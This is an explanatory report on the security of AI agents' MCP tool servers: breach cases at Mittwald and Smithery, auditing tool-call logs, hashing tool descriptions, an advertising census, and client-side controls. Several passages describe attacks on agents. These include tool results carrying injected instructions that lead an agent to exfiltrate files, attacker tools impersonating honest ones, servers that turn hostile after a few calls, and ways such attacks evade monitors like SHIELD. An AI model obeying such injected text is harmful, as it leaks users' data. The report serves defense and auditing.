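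Attackers struck again in the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in the company's website, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*. The company closed mStudio and SSH a second time and reopened them the next day. It said it had found no sign of access to its internal systems. The tool server was still offline on 13 November, and Mittwald was directing customers to its command-line program instead.

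Mittwald had promised a detailed account for that week, but Cornelißen was still waiting for it on 13 November. The company also had not said whether the flaw was in its own code or in a shared MCP library. Other operators need to know because a flaw in a shared library could affect their servers too.

On 20 October, the day before the attacker's first test, the MCP project published five security warnings about its official library for the TypeScript programming language. According to Cornelißen's *MCP-SDK* (2026), one flaw could send one client's answers to another, and a second made servers accept tokens issued for a different service. The timing may be a coincidence, and no published account connects these flaws with Mittwald.

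### Which credentials had to be replaced

Mittwald revoked all the session tokens and, as a precaution, blocked customers' API keys, which let programs log in. It could do this on its own because it had issued the tokens and keys.

Revoking a token doesn't undo what an attacker has already done with it. The attacker could have used a token to add an SSH key to a project, then come back later with that key. Mittwald therefore asked customers to check their API keys, project tokens and SSH keys and delete any they didn't recognise. Only the customer can do this reliably, and an agency with many employees may struggle to tell who owns each key.

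Projects also contain credentials for databases, mail accounts and outside services. According to *Mittwald gehackt*, a news item by Cyberdine Systems, another web host, some projects showed signs that the attacker had fetched files, databases or mailboxes. If one of those files held a key to a payment service, Mittwald could not cancel the key, so the customer had to ask the payment service for a new one.

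Mittwald told everyone who had used the tool server after 27 October to assume that the attacker had got in and to replace all these credentials. The advice covered far more than the 56 projects with known traces, which was sensible because the attacker had disguised the access attempts and the scans could have missed something.

Mittwald emailed the customers who had used the server and personally contacted those whose data showed signs of having been copied. It also gave agencies a message to send to their own clients, who might never have heard of Mittwald. Nobody had a comparable list of users for postmark-mcp, because npm counts downloads but doesn't require people to give their names to install a package.

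Many operators would find revocation harder because their servers act in accounts at other companies. They often use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found that 81 used it to connect to users' accounts elsewhere. They could test only a small part of the 2,428 OAuth servers they found, so the share may differ among the rest.

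If someone broke into one of those 81 servers, the operator would have to cancel its own tokens. It would also have to cancel the tokens that the other companies had issued, or ask each user to disconnect the server in the settings of their account with the other company.

### The flaw in Smithery's hosting

Unlike Mittwald, which ran one server for its own platform, Smithery runs servers written by many authors, so a flaw in its systems can expose users of all of them. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, discovered such a flaw on 10 June 2025.

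An author who wants Smithery to host a server submits a GitHub project with a settings file. Smithery's build machine follows the settings to turn the code into a running server. The machine failed to check one of these settings, so an author could obtain files from outside the submitted project. One of these files contained Smithery's key for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the servers.

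The build machine needed the key to store finished programs, but the key also let its holder run commands on the machines in Smithery's account. The account contained 3,243 applications. Most were hosted tool servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own service.

To test how far the access went, GitGuardian ran a harmless command on one server and recorded the traffic reaching a server, which included a client's key for Brave, a search company. The same method would have worked on the other servers and could have exposed thousands of users' credentials for hundreds of services.

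GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the key on 14 June and completed the repair on 15 June.

GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. That would be more reassuring if GitGuardian had said how long the flaw had existed and whether anyone had searched Smithery's and Fly.io's logs for earlier use. Users would have seen no sign of a thief who only recorded traffic.

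The public account came out on 15 October, four months after the repair. Its timeline includes no warning to users. If a thief had copied users' keys in June, many would probably still have worked in October, because most MCP servers rely on long-lived keys for other services. Smithery could replace its own Fly.io key in a day, but it couldn't cancel a key that Brave had issued.

Asking thousands of people to replace their keys when there was no sign of theft would have been a lot of trouble to avoid a small risk. Still, users whose keys gave access to something valuable might have wanted to decide for themselves, which they could do only if they knew about the flaw.

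### One repair for thousands of servers

Smithery fixed the flaw for every server it hosted within two days of the report, and the server authors didn't have to do anything. If thousands of authors had each run their own server with the same flaw, somebody would have had to find every one of them and persuade them to fix it.

Fixing a vulnerable server can be slow, as the warnings about the TypeScript library show. The MCP project released corrected versions of the library, but Cornelißen notes that for three of the five flaws, each operator must also change a setting or some of the server's own code. An operator who only updates the library may wrongly believe that the server is safe.

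Some operators can't be reached. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and prepared warnings about 68 flaws. Some developers fixed theirs within a day, while others didn't answer for weeks. Some had abandoned their projects but left the servers running. A company that hosts such a server can switch it off even if the developer has disappeared.

When a host runs many servers under one account, one stolen key can give access to all of them. Hosts can reduce this risk by limiting what each key can do. If the key on Smithery's build machine had given access only to the stored programs, a thief could not have used it to run commands on the live servers. The thief might still have been able to tamper with the stored programs, so the build machine would have remained a valuable target.

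Central hosting is therefore better for removing bad servers and repairing flawed ones, if the host separates its keys and responds quickly, but it is a worse place to keep credentials for sensitive accounts. A user who wants an agent to manage a Mittwald website already has to trust Mittwald. Connecting through a server hosted at Smithery would mean also trusting Smithery, and possibly the server's author.

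### What outsiders can learn about a remote server

An outsider can check a remote server by looking up its address, trying to read its tool list and, if the server allows it, calling the tools. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers and could use the tools of 40.55% of them without logging in.

The servers that are easiest to inspect are often the least important. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records. Outsiders can find a mistake like that, but they would need an account to inspect a server that requires a login, such as Mittwald's.

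A test that calls the tools can also miss a server that changes its behaviour. Padilla's test for rug pulls saves the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls one tool, and requests the list again. The server in the Deadbugz proposals changed its descriptions only after three tool calls, so this test alone would probably have missed it.

A remote server may run different code from what is in its repository, so a clean scan of the repository is only weak evidence that the running server is safe. A blocklist also cannot identify a bad remote server by a fingerprint of its code, as it can with a package.

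A server's address also gives some information about where it runs. The Hacker News reports that 15.6% of the 5,095 hostnames in OX Security's October 2026 study led to machines outside the United States. About 23 hostnames (0.45%) led to services that make a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. A company could reasonably refuse to send customer data to someone's home computer. But operators can start on an American machine and later forward traffic to another country, so a company that cares about location can't rely on a single check.

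### Blocklists for addresses that change hands or disappear

A blocklist would not have helped Mittwald's customers. Nobody knew before 4 November that the server was leaking tokens, and after that day the server was off. If a client maker had blocked it anyway, somebody would have had to remove the entry once Mittwald had repaired the server. Blocklist entries for honest operators therefore need a review date, unlike entries for servers run by thieves.

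A server address on an expired domain is harmless until a stranger buys the domain, so a list of known malicious servers would not include the six hostnames that OX found on expired domains. A client that had pinned the address would not detect a sale either, because the address stays the same when the owner changes.

Directories could suspend a listing when its hostname stops working, as 2.3% of the hostnames in OX's study had, and ask the publisher for fresh proof of identity before restoring it. They would have to check often enough to catch the gap between owners. They could also check the domain's registration date, because a date later than the listing suggests that somebody has since bought the domain.

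Blocking a hostname can also block servers that were not compromised. OX's 15,465 servers shared 5,095 hostnames, an average of about three per hostname. Some of these were probably the same server listed in several directories, but a hosting company may also put different authors' servers under one hostname.

Servers can also disappear much faster than domains expire. Padilla scanned the internet for tool servers four times in July 2026 and counted those that answered correctly in MCP's format. Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer on 24 July.

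The figure probably overstates how many had gone for good. Padilla's possible explanations include laptops going offline and hosting services restarting, and those servers may have come back the next day. The scanner confirmed 140 servers on 18 July and 464 on 21 July, although it tried only 13% more addresses. It evidently became much better at confirming servers in those three days, so changes in the scanner may also explain some of the later fall.

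Even if the true figure is half as high, a blocklist of addresses would go out of date quickly, because an operator can move the same server to a new address that isn't on the list. It would be better to keep entries for servers that stop answering, and record when each last answered, than to delete them. Otherwise a malicious server could go offline for a few days and return to its old address unblocked.

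A directory that rechecks servers once a week will miss one that is up for only two days between checks. A check when a client connects would catch it, because the server has to be online at that moment.

A missing server also doesn't show that anyone has repaired a flaw. Padilla rated 41 of the servers found on 21 July as critical, the highest level of risk. Nine of those (22%) were missing three days later, compared with about 43% of the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the most dangerous servers tend to stay up longer, which gives researchers more time to reach their operators.

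## Auditing what agents ask of tool servers

Outsiders can learn little about a remote server, but its users can record everything their agents send it and what it sends back. An audit checks that record at regular intervals. It can detect that a server has changed, asks for too much data or returns suspicious results, but it usually can't detect a server that secretly copies data while doing its job properly.

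### The steps of an audit

Suppose a travel agency's agents search for flights, convert currencies and send mail through a dozen tool servers, and the agency audits them once a month.

The agency starts its audit by listing the tool servers in use, which may include some that nobody approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that searches a company's computers for AI agents. The program recognises a tool server by the command that started it and, where possible, links it to the agent that launched it. For each user, it reports whether a tool is running, ran in the past 30 days, is only installed or has left only traces, and whether it is on the company's approved list. A remote server starts no program on the user's computer, so the agency also has to collect the addresses in each client's settings.

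Next, the agency records a baseline for each server, including its version or address, the full list of tools with their descriptions and inputs, and a few weeks of ordinary calls. The calls show how often agents use each tool, what kinds of data they send and which tools they use together. If a server was already malicious, its malicious behavior will look normal in the baseline, so somebody should read the tool descriptions and any public code before trusting the baseline.

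Each month the agency should draw a separate random sample of calls to each server, because a sample from the whole log would contain hardly any calls to rarely used servers. It might also read every call of the riskiest kinds, such as payments and emails to new addresses. A program can compare the descriptions, the number of calls and the destinations with the baseline, but a person or a language model has to read the inputs and results.

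A difference from the baseline still needs an explanation. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' logs, treats detecting unusual behaviour and diagnosing failures as separate tasks. If flight searches double in March, the cause may be the Easter holidays. The investigator looks for other ordinary causes, such as a new model in the client or an announced server release, and can repeat a suspicious call with invented data. If theft looks likely, the operator may be responsible, so the agency should save its evidence before contacting them.

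The agency then either blocks the server and replaces the credentials it held, or clears it. When the agency clears a server, it records the reason and updates the baseline so that the same difference doesn't raise another alarm next month. But a server that changes a little each month could then drift a long way without looking unusual. Comparing the server with its original baseline as well as the updated one would expose this.

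### What a log entry should hold

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) point out in *ChainWatch* that the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls. The contents of a log therefore depend on the client. For an audit, each entry should give the time, the user, the task, the model, the server, the tool, the inputs, the result and whether a person approved the call. It should also identify the tool description that the model read. The log has to list the other tools the model could have chosen so that auditors can check whether agents favour one server over its rivals.

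Clients sometimes record only the tool's name, which can be misleading. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, connected a client to an honest server and an attacker's server. The honest server had a tool, data_fetch_and_store, that fetched and saved a dataset. The researchers gave the attacker's tool twelve different combinations of name, description and inputs. They tested five models on each combination with ten wordings of the same request, each repeated five times.

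In one combination, the attacker's tool copied the honest tool's name and description and accepted the inputs needed for the task. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 called the attacker's tool in all 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 84%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for clarification in the rest of its trials. Half of the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but the first three models still called the attacker's tool every time.

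A model that picked at random between two identical tools would be right about half the time. Choosing the wrong one every time suggests that the choice depended on something incidental, perhaps the order of the tools in the list, so the rates may be quite different in another client. But in all of those trials, a log of tool names would have looked the same whichever server ran. Anbiaee and colleagues avoided this problem by also logging an identifier for the server, which they treated as the definitive record of which server had handled the call.

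Looking for duplicate names would not be enough either. When the attacker's tool had a copied name but a description and inputs unrelated to the task, no model chose it in more than 2% of trials. DeepSeek V3 chose a tool with an unrelated name half the time, and Gemini 42% of the time, when its description claimed official approval and its inputs fitted the task. Claude never chose it. An auditor should therefore check each call's server against the one the company approved for that job. The entry should identify a local server by its package and version, and a remote server by its address.

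A full log is itself worth stealing, because it contains customers' details and perhaps passwords. The client can replace each password with a hash, the short fingerprint that ClawHub used to identify skills. An auditor could then still see that the same password had gone to two servers. (This works only for long, random passwords and keys, since a thief can guess short ones and compare the hashes.)

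### Patterns in the calls

A currency converter needs an amount and two currencies. If it also has an input called "context" that agents fill with the customer's passport number, the auditor should ask why. Shen and colleagues list tools that request more access than they need as a threat. An auditor can see such a request in the input specification before anybody calls the tool. The agent may also be at fault, since Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which agents put unnecessary personal data into tool inputs with no sign of a malicious server. In either case, the agency can remove the input or stop the client from filling it.

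An unexplained rise in how often agents choose one server over its competitors is another reason to investigate, because promotional wording in a tool's description can bias a model towards that tool. Suppose the agency's agents normally divide their flight searches evenly between two servers, and one week 120 out of 200 searches go to the same server. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in fewer than one week in a hundred. This calculation treats each search as a separate choice, but an agent that runs 20 searches for one customer may have chosen a server only once. The auditor should check whether the favoured server's description has changed, whether the other server was offline and whether the client has switched models.

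A tool's results can contain instructions to the model as well as answers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) describes how text in a public post can lead an agent to read a private file with one legitimate tool and send it away with another. An auditor can search results for commands, names of other tools and requests to hide something from the user. The server that returned the text may not be malicious, since a mail server has to pass on whatever strangers write. Blocking it would cut the agency off from its mail, and the attacker could still post the same text elsewhere.

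Some attacks can be detected only from the order of calls. Narayan and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. Each call could be legitimate on its own. They propose a monitor that would assign every call to one of six attack stages and look for suspicious progressions in the last ten calls. One of its rules would block a call that sends data out of the system soon after another call read it from a sensitive source.

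The monitor is only a design, which Narayan and colleagues traced by hand through five attacks from earlier research. They measured no error rates because they knew of no suitable recordings of multi-step attacks. False alarms could be a serious problem, since the travel agency's agents read bookings and send them to customers all day. The destination is probably a better clue than the order of these actions. A booking sent to an address that doesn't appear in it deserves attention.

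### Comparing tool descriptions by hash

To detect changed descriptions, the auditor asks the running server for its tool list and hashes each tool's name, description and input specification. The input specification matters because, as Shen and colleagues note, it can contain further free text that the model reads. A different hash at the next audit means that something has changed. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the auditor also has to keep the text.

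A trivial difference in how two programs prepare the text can cause a false alarm. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared a scanner's stored hashes with fresh ones and at first found 781 mismatches. Of these, 34 arose only because one program had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other had not. Servers may also return their tools in a different order each time, so it is better to hash each tool separately than to hash the whole list.

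Bharti followed the Official MCP Registry for 89 days, up to 28 July 2026. About 3.3% of servers changed their descriptions in an average 30-day period. Towards the end, that meant about 39 changed descriptions a day. Bharti recommends checking a server again whenever its hash changes, and checking the whole catalogue at intervals to catch the rest. Checking 19,000 servers weekly would take about 2,700 checks a day.

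Bharti tested whether auditors could save effort by concentrating on servers that had changed often before. Rechecking the top 5% of servers, ranked by past changes, caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any earlier changes to rank them by. About half of all description changes were on servers that had arrived since the ranking.

These figures cover the registry's descriptions, which can't exceed 100 characters. The model reads the server's tool descriptions instead, and nobody seems to have measured how often those change. Padilla warns that a running server may differ substantially from its registry entry because of its version or the operator's settings. An auditor who only watches the registry could therefore miss a rug pull. An auditor who queries the server only once could miss it too, since some servers, such as the one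 in the Deadbugz proposals, change their descriptions later.

Most changes are presumably innocent. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the servers with more than one version had made a silent change, such as rewriting a description under the same name. These servers had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. Code size might explain part of this difference, since larger code bases contain more weaknesses and may change more often. A silent change is a good reason to read a server's code early, but it is weak evidence of the author's intentions.

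A server can also change its behaviour without changing any of its descriptions. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by saving a tool's responses to a set of test inputs, later resending a secretly chosen subset, and comparing the new responses with the old ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. In repeated tests of 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks, seven tools gave different responses even though their versions were pinned. Three of those changed after the same version was reinstalled, possibly because the reinstallation brought in newer dependencies, as happened on Corelight's workstation.

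In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced tools with altered copies. On eight of the tools, the method accepted a replacement in 0.6% of checks when it used 32 random test inputs and required identical responses. On two others it accepted the replacement every time, because none of the test inputs triggered the altered behaviour. The method also can't detect theft that leaves the responses unchanged. An auditor can use it freely only on tools that look things up, since testing a payment tool this way would mean making payments.

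### An outside audit of 332,130 addresses

Outsiders can't see other people's logs, but they can call public servers and examine the results. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues did this for *Ads for Agents*, their census of tool servers that return paid advertising. Although an ad isn't theft, it can lead an agent to recommend a product because somebody paid, and the user may never find out.

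They first collected server addresses from advertising networks, software packages with "mcp" in their names, 41 directories and client settings published on GitHub. They also searched the public logs of security certificates for hostnames containing "mcp" and tried the usual server paths on each. After merging duplicates, they had 332,130 addresses.

On 12 November, a scan contacted every address without logging in, and 101,363 completed the connection and listed what they offered. Another 159,724 required a login. The remaining 71,000 or so were presumably offline or not tool servers.

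Calling an unknown tool can, for example, send a message or charge an advertiser for a click. The researchers therefore called only tools that their developers had marked as read-only or whose names suggested that they only read data. They avoided tools that appeared to handle private data or billable events. A language model generated suitable inputs. The researchers opened no ad links, since that might have registered a click, and they limited their request rate.

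These rules don't guarantee safety, because a server's author can mark a harmful tool as read-only. But a dishonest server could gain little from invented inputs. The rules narrowed the roughly 1.18 million tools on the servers that answered to 39%, and the researchers got usable results from 214,186 tools.

Searches for advertising terms and links flagged 30,509 servers. Many of the matches were unrelated to advertising, such as "commission" in "European Commission" and "sponsor" in references to clinical trials. Language models then examined a selection of servers using a written definition of an ad. They confirmed evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that had answered. The evidence was in descriptions or other metadata for 495 of these servers and in the results of calls for 226, with 142 counted in both groups.

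From their sample, the researchers estimate that about 496 servers return ads in their results, but their direct count found only 226. Either the direct count missed more than half of these servers, or the single model used for the estimate labeled results as ads more readily than the two models that had to agree on each confirmed case.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 65% of the links hid their destination. About 42% of the ads gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, which included the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results carry a standard mark for each ad, so that a client can show it to the user regardless of what the model writes.

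The researchers also tested whether servers chose their ads to suit the query. They asked each tool one question on each of two topics, first in a plain form and then in a different form, usually with words such as "buy" and "online" added. They sent all four queries five times, 15 minutes apart, in a new session each time. To score how similar the ads were in a pair of responses, they divided the number of ads that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either, so a score of 1 means the same ads and 0 means none in common.

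Repeats of the same query scored 0.938 on average. The score fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the form of the question changed. Without the repeats, the researchers couldn't have known how much of these drops was random variation. A company that suspects a server can also repeat identical queries. If the results vary widely, a difference between two employees' results is weak evidence of tampering.

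Tools varied widely around the averages. The topic made no difference to the ads in 45% of tools, while 29% replaced almost all their ads when the topic changed.

In the census, the researchers could not examine the servers that required a login, which outnumbered those that answered. Their list also left out servers with no public trace. The two largest directories they found, PulseMCP and mcpservers.org, blocked automated collection, although other sources may have listed some of the same servers. The researchers sent most tools only one query, from one location and within a few days. Their program identified itself by name, so an operator could have hidden ads from it. Because they wrote the queries themselves, the results don't show how often real users receive ads.

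Ads are also easier to find than theft, because an ad has to appear in the result to be useful to the advertiser, so a server with no ads may still be stealing.

### How many calls an audit needs

Suppose a server misbehaves in a fraction p of its calls, and an auditor checks n of them. All n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the auditor catches the server with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

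If a server misbehaves in one call in ten, an auditor needs 29 calls for a 95% chance of catching it. At one in 100, the auditor needs 299 calls, and at one in 1,000, about 2,995. An audit of 300 calls would catch a server that misbehaves in one call in 1,000 only about 26% of the time.

False alarms matter as much. In 10,000 calls, a server that misbehaves with probability p = 0.001 per call does so about ten times. If the auditor's checks wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless calls, they also produce about ten false alarms, so an alarm is about as likely to be false as true.

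One person can investigate 20 alarms in a day or two, but a company that checks 10,000 calls from each of 100 servers, one of them malicious, will have about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones. It would do better to rank the servers by number of alarms first. The malicious server would have about 20 and a typical honest one about ten, so the malicious server should be near the top of the list.

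The formula assumes that the auditor samples at random, that each call is equally likely to be bad, regardless of the others, and that the auditor recognises every bad call. All three assumptions may be false in practice. A server might cheat only on payments above a certain amount, or only against one company. Anyone not targeted could then check any number of their own calls and find nothing. The agency should therefore read all its riskiest calls as well as a random sample.

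Recognising bad calls matters even more. An auditor who notices only half of them needs about 5,990 calls for a 95% chance of catching a server with p = 0.001. If the log shows no sign of the misbehaviour, no number of calls is enough. The later versions of postmark-mcp copied every ordinary message, so p was close to 1, but the call log would not have shown the copying.

Another problem with test calls is that a server may be able to distinguish them from real ones. Querying each tool only once, as in most of the advertising census, is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If a tool shows an ad in one response out of ten, a single query has a 90% chance of missing it.

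### How often automatic detectors are wrong

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is far better than published detectors achieve. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained programs to recognise attacks in recordings of completed agent sessions. The main collection, RAS-Eval, had 605 clean sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered tool inputs, tool results or both. The second, ATBench, had about 500 clean sessions and 500 attacked ones, with a wider range of attacks.

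On RAS-Eval, the program that best separated attacked sessions from clean ones caught 92.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.1% of the clean sessions. On ATBench, the best program caught 61.3% of the attacks and flagged 21.1% of the clean sessions. The table applies these rates to 10,000 cases, ten of them bad. A case is a single call in the first row and a whole session in the others.

| Detector | Bad cases caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
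|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Zavrak, on RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 9 | 709 |
| Zavrak, on ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 6 | 2,108 |

Reviewing the 709 false alarms in the second row would take one person about 118 hours at ten minutes each. A detector like this can rank sessions for human review, but letting it block servers by itself would be reckless.

The RAS-Eval result may also overstate how well the program detects attacks. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the clean ones from eight, so the program could have partly learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak could not rule this out. In another test on RAS-Eval, a different detector caught only 37% of the attacks that changed only a tool's inputs. There were just 57 examples of these, but the weakness makes sense because a wrong file name looks much like a right one.

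Zavrak also tested detection without the contents of inputs and results, using only facts such as the tool's name and the length of the result. This detector scored 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best program with access to the contents scored 0.975. Companies that leave the contents out of their logs for privacy therefore lose most of the information this kind of detector needs.

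Buyers of such detectors should ask how the seller tested them. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, the score without contents rose from 0.64 to about 0.90, because the program had mostly learned which tools went with which tasks.

*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tests SHIELD, a monitor that runs during the session, against servers that behave honestly for several calls and then turn hostile, mostly by returning false or incomplete results. SHIELD treats the early calls as its baseline, checks later results for missing fields and unusual numbers, and can use a language model to judge whether a result is plausible. Across six models, it cut the share of successful attacks from 69.5% to 42.7%.

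SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of harmless calls on average, and its overall accuracy was 66.2%. If false alarms were independent, ten harmless calls would have a 55% chance of triggering at least one. SHIELD did worst against servers that withheld data altogether, because it could detect that data was missing but not supply it. It also did badly when a server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price, and those attacks still succeeded 74% of the time.

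An attacker could also change the results so slowly that no single step looked unusual. If a server is hostile from its first call, SHIELD may learn the hostile behaviour as normal. An auditor is more likely to avoid this by examining the server before recording the baseline.

### Harms that no call log shows

If a remote server secretly copies data, the log still looks normal. The operator might sell the data or keep it for years, and later calls would not reveal this.

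The log also does not show what a local server does outside its tool calls. The MIOU servers, for example, fetched their malware outside their tool calls. To see such activity, the agency would have to monitor the files the server opens and the connections it makes.

When a thief uses stolen credentials elsewhere, such as the session tokens taken from Mittwald, the agent's log does not record that use either. Only the service that accepts the credentials might have a record of it, so an audit should include the login records of the accounts that agents use, if the provider makes them available.

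When one server's description leads the model to misuse another server, an auditor can trace the cause only if the log includes the descriptions of every server connected at the time.

Bait data can sometimes reveal that a tool server is secretly copying what agents send it. The travel agency could invent a customer with an email address that it uses nowhere else, and send the address to only one tool server. If a stranger later writes to that address, the server or someone with access to its data has probably leaked it. If nobody writes, that proves very little, because a thief may have no use for a traveller's email address.

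## What large and small clients can do

If the travel agency's audit reveals that a server is stealing, the agency can stop using that server, but other companies' agents will go on calling it. If the client's maker learns of the theft and can reach the clients already in use, it could stop all of them from calling the server.

Clients and their makers differ widely. Claude and ChatGPT come from large AI companies, Cursor is a commercial code editor, and Cline and Goose are open-source agents that run on the user's own machine. Each of the five has its own directory of tool servers.

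| | Claude | ChatGPT | Cursor | Cline | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Automatic for all, deeper for some | Yes | By hand | Yes, as of 2025 | Unclear |
| Repeat checks | Promised, no schedule | Automatic, when a server changes | By hand, for each plugin update | Unclear | Malware lookup when a server starts |
| User reports | Complaints can lead to removal | Unclear | Security email address | Discord channel for questions | Unclear |
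| Maker's view of tool calls | Probably, for remote servers | Probably, for remote servers | Unclear | Only if the client reports back | Only if the client reports back |
| Blocking an installed server | Possible for remote servers, not promised | Unclear | Through an organisation's blocklist | Through an organisation's allow-list | Through the malware lookup |

### Reviews at Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor

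Anthropic offers the same directory of tool servers, which it calls connectors, in every Claude product, from the phone app to the coding agent. A decision to list or delist a connector therefore applies to all of these products.

According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, a connector marked Verified has been reviewed for quality and security, while one marked Community has passed only automated checks. Anthropic warns that verification is not a security audit. The label also does little to limit the damage a connector could do. Anthropic tells users that a Community connector's tools get the same access as any other connector's once a user connects it. Claude can recommend any connector in the directory during a chat, so a user may first hear of a barely reviewed server from Claude, and many people would take that as an endorsement.

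Anthropic forbids hidden instructions, descriptions that don't match what a tool does, interference with other servers' tools, and collection of conversation data a server doesn't need. It also forbids advertising, which would exclude the servers that Pouryousef and colleagues found returning ads. Developers must supply a test account with sample data, so reviewers can call tools behind a login, which outside researchers usually can't. But a malicious developer might program the server to recognise the test account and behave well whenever someone uses it.

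OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover everything in the ChatGPT directory, where a plugin can contain tool servers, skills or both. OpenAI reviews a plugin before its developer can publish it. It also verifies the organisation behind any remote server, according to its *Prepare remote MCP capabilities for plugin submission*.

After a server is published, OpenAI automatically picks up changes to it and puts eligible ones live once they pass automated checks. A hostile change to a tool description might therefore reach users without a person having read it. If the operator changed only the code, the automated checks might have nothing to compare, because the code runs on the operator's machines. Developers who change a skill, however, have to upload a new package.

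Cursor relies more on manual review. In *Marketplace security*, the company says it works with a small group of trusted partners, requires every plugin to be open source and manually reviews each update. This protects the files in a plugin well. But if one of those files contains only the address of a remote server, the operator can change the server without updating the plugin, and Cursor's reviewers would have no new file to read.

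### Written powers and documented removals

Anthropic can remove any software from its directories at any time and for any reason, including user complaints and security concerns. It reserves the right to test listed servers but accepts no obligation to monitor them. It does promise ongoing reviews in its directory policy, but doesn't say how often they happen. Neither document mentions disconnecting existing users when Anthropic removes a server.

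Anthropic stores the access tokens that Claude uses to call a remote connector and deletes them when the user disconnects it. In an emergency, Anthropic could presumably delete them without waiting for the user, which would stop Claude from calling the server on the user's behalf. The user would still have to revoke any credentials that the server's operator held for the user's accounts on other services.

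Cursor says it immediately removes any plugin that it considers a risk to users, and it takes reports by email. It doesn't say whether removing a plugin also disables copies already installed.

There is better evidence of enforcement for extensions to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, than for tool servers. Microsoft (2025) reported in June that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. Its support team usually answers a report within one business day, security experts examine the reported extension, and Microsoft publishes a list of the extensions it removes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor do not appear to have published comparable figures for tool servers, so it is hard to judge how often they use their powers.

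When Microsoft removes an extension as malware, VS Code also uninstalls existing copies and refuses new installations. Microsoft can do this because it controls both the marketplace and the program that runs the extensions. Nobody could do the same for postmark-mcp. Even a forced uninstall would probably have left MIOU's separate clipboard hijacker in place.

Microsoft has also planned a registry of tool servers for Windows. Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, lists the proposed requirements, which include signed code, declared privileges, a security test and a ban on silently changing a tool's definition. Signatures would help with removal because they tie a program to its publisher, so Windows could refuse everything from a publisher whose approval Microsoft had withdrawn. Stanley gives no example of a server that Microsoft had refused or removed under these rules.

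### Goose's malware lookup

A small project can't review thousands of servers, but it can use other people's findings. Goose, an agent that the payments company Block started, checks packages against OSV, the public malware database. shellz-n-stuff (2025) wrote the check, which Goose adopted on 27 August 2025. When a user activates a local server, Goose reads the package's name and any version from the launch command. It then looks up the package in OSV and doesn't start the server if it finds a malware entry.

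This lookup can stop a copy that nobody else can reach. Suppose a Goose user had been running postmark-mcp when OSV listed it on 26 September 2025. The next time the user activated the server, Goose should have found the entry and refused to start it. The lookup would have found nothing during the nine days before the listing.

The lookup covers only packages from npm and PyPI, so it misses remote servers and projects cloned from GitHub, such as MIOU's. If OSV doesn't respond, Goose lets the package start unchecked. Blocking it instead would stop every Goose user from starting such servers whenever OSV had an outage, and many of them would probably turn the check off.

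If the launch command doesn't specify a version, Goose blocks the package when any version has a malware entry. The contributor expected this to cause trouble only rarely, because few packages return to normal use after an attack. Three months later, attackers released bad versions of Postman's tool server. Under the original rule, a user who asked for the newest version would have got an error even after Postman had published a clean one. Asking for the clean version by number would have avoided the error.

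False reports cause the same problem for packages that were never malicious. A reviewer of the proposal asked what users should do about false reports, and suggested sending them to the OpenSSF repository that supplies OSV's entries. In May 2026, Goose would presumably have stopped users from starting the tool servers that OSV had wrongly listed as malware.

The check still seems to be in use. Goose's *Using Extensions* and *Prompt Injection Detection* both described it in May 2026. Releasebot's *goose Release Notes* (2026), which collects the project's announcements, lists no removal between 2 October and 26 November. This isn't conclusive, because the project rewrote much of its extension code in that period and release notes can omit changes.

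Another open-source agent, Hermes Agent, has copied the idea. The code for its *OSV malware check for MCP extension packages* credits Goose and gives a typical delay of about 0.3 seconds. Like Goose, Hermes Agent lets a package start after a network error. The delay is so short that almost any client could do the same check. Startup is also a good time to check, because Zhao and colleagues observed that most clients restart every configured server at each launch without asking.

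### Controls in 1,723 open-source clients

The July 2026 study by Majeed and colleagues also shows how open-source clients combine logs, approval prompts and allow-lists that switch servers and tools on or off.

| Controls in the client | Share of clients |
|---|---|
| Log of some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Allow-list | 77.2% |
| Approval prompt | 37.2% |
| All three | 32.3% |
| Log and allow-list, but no prompt | 40.0% |
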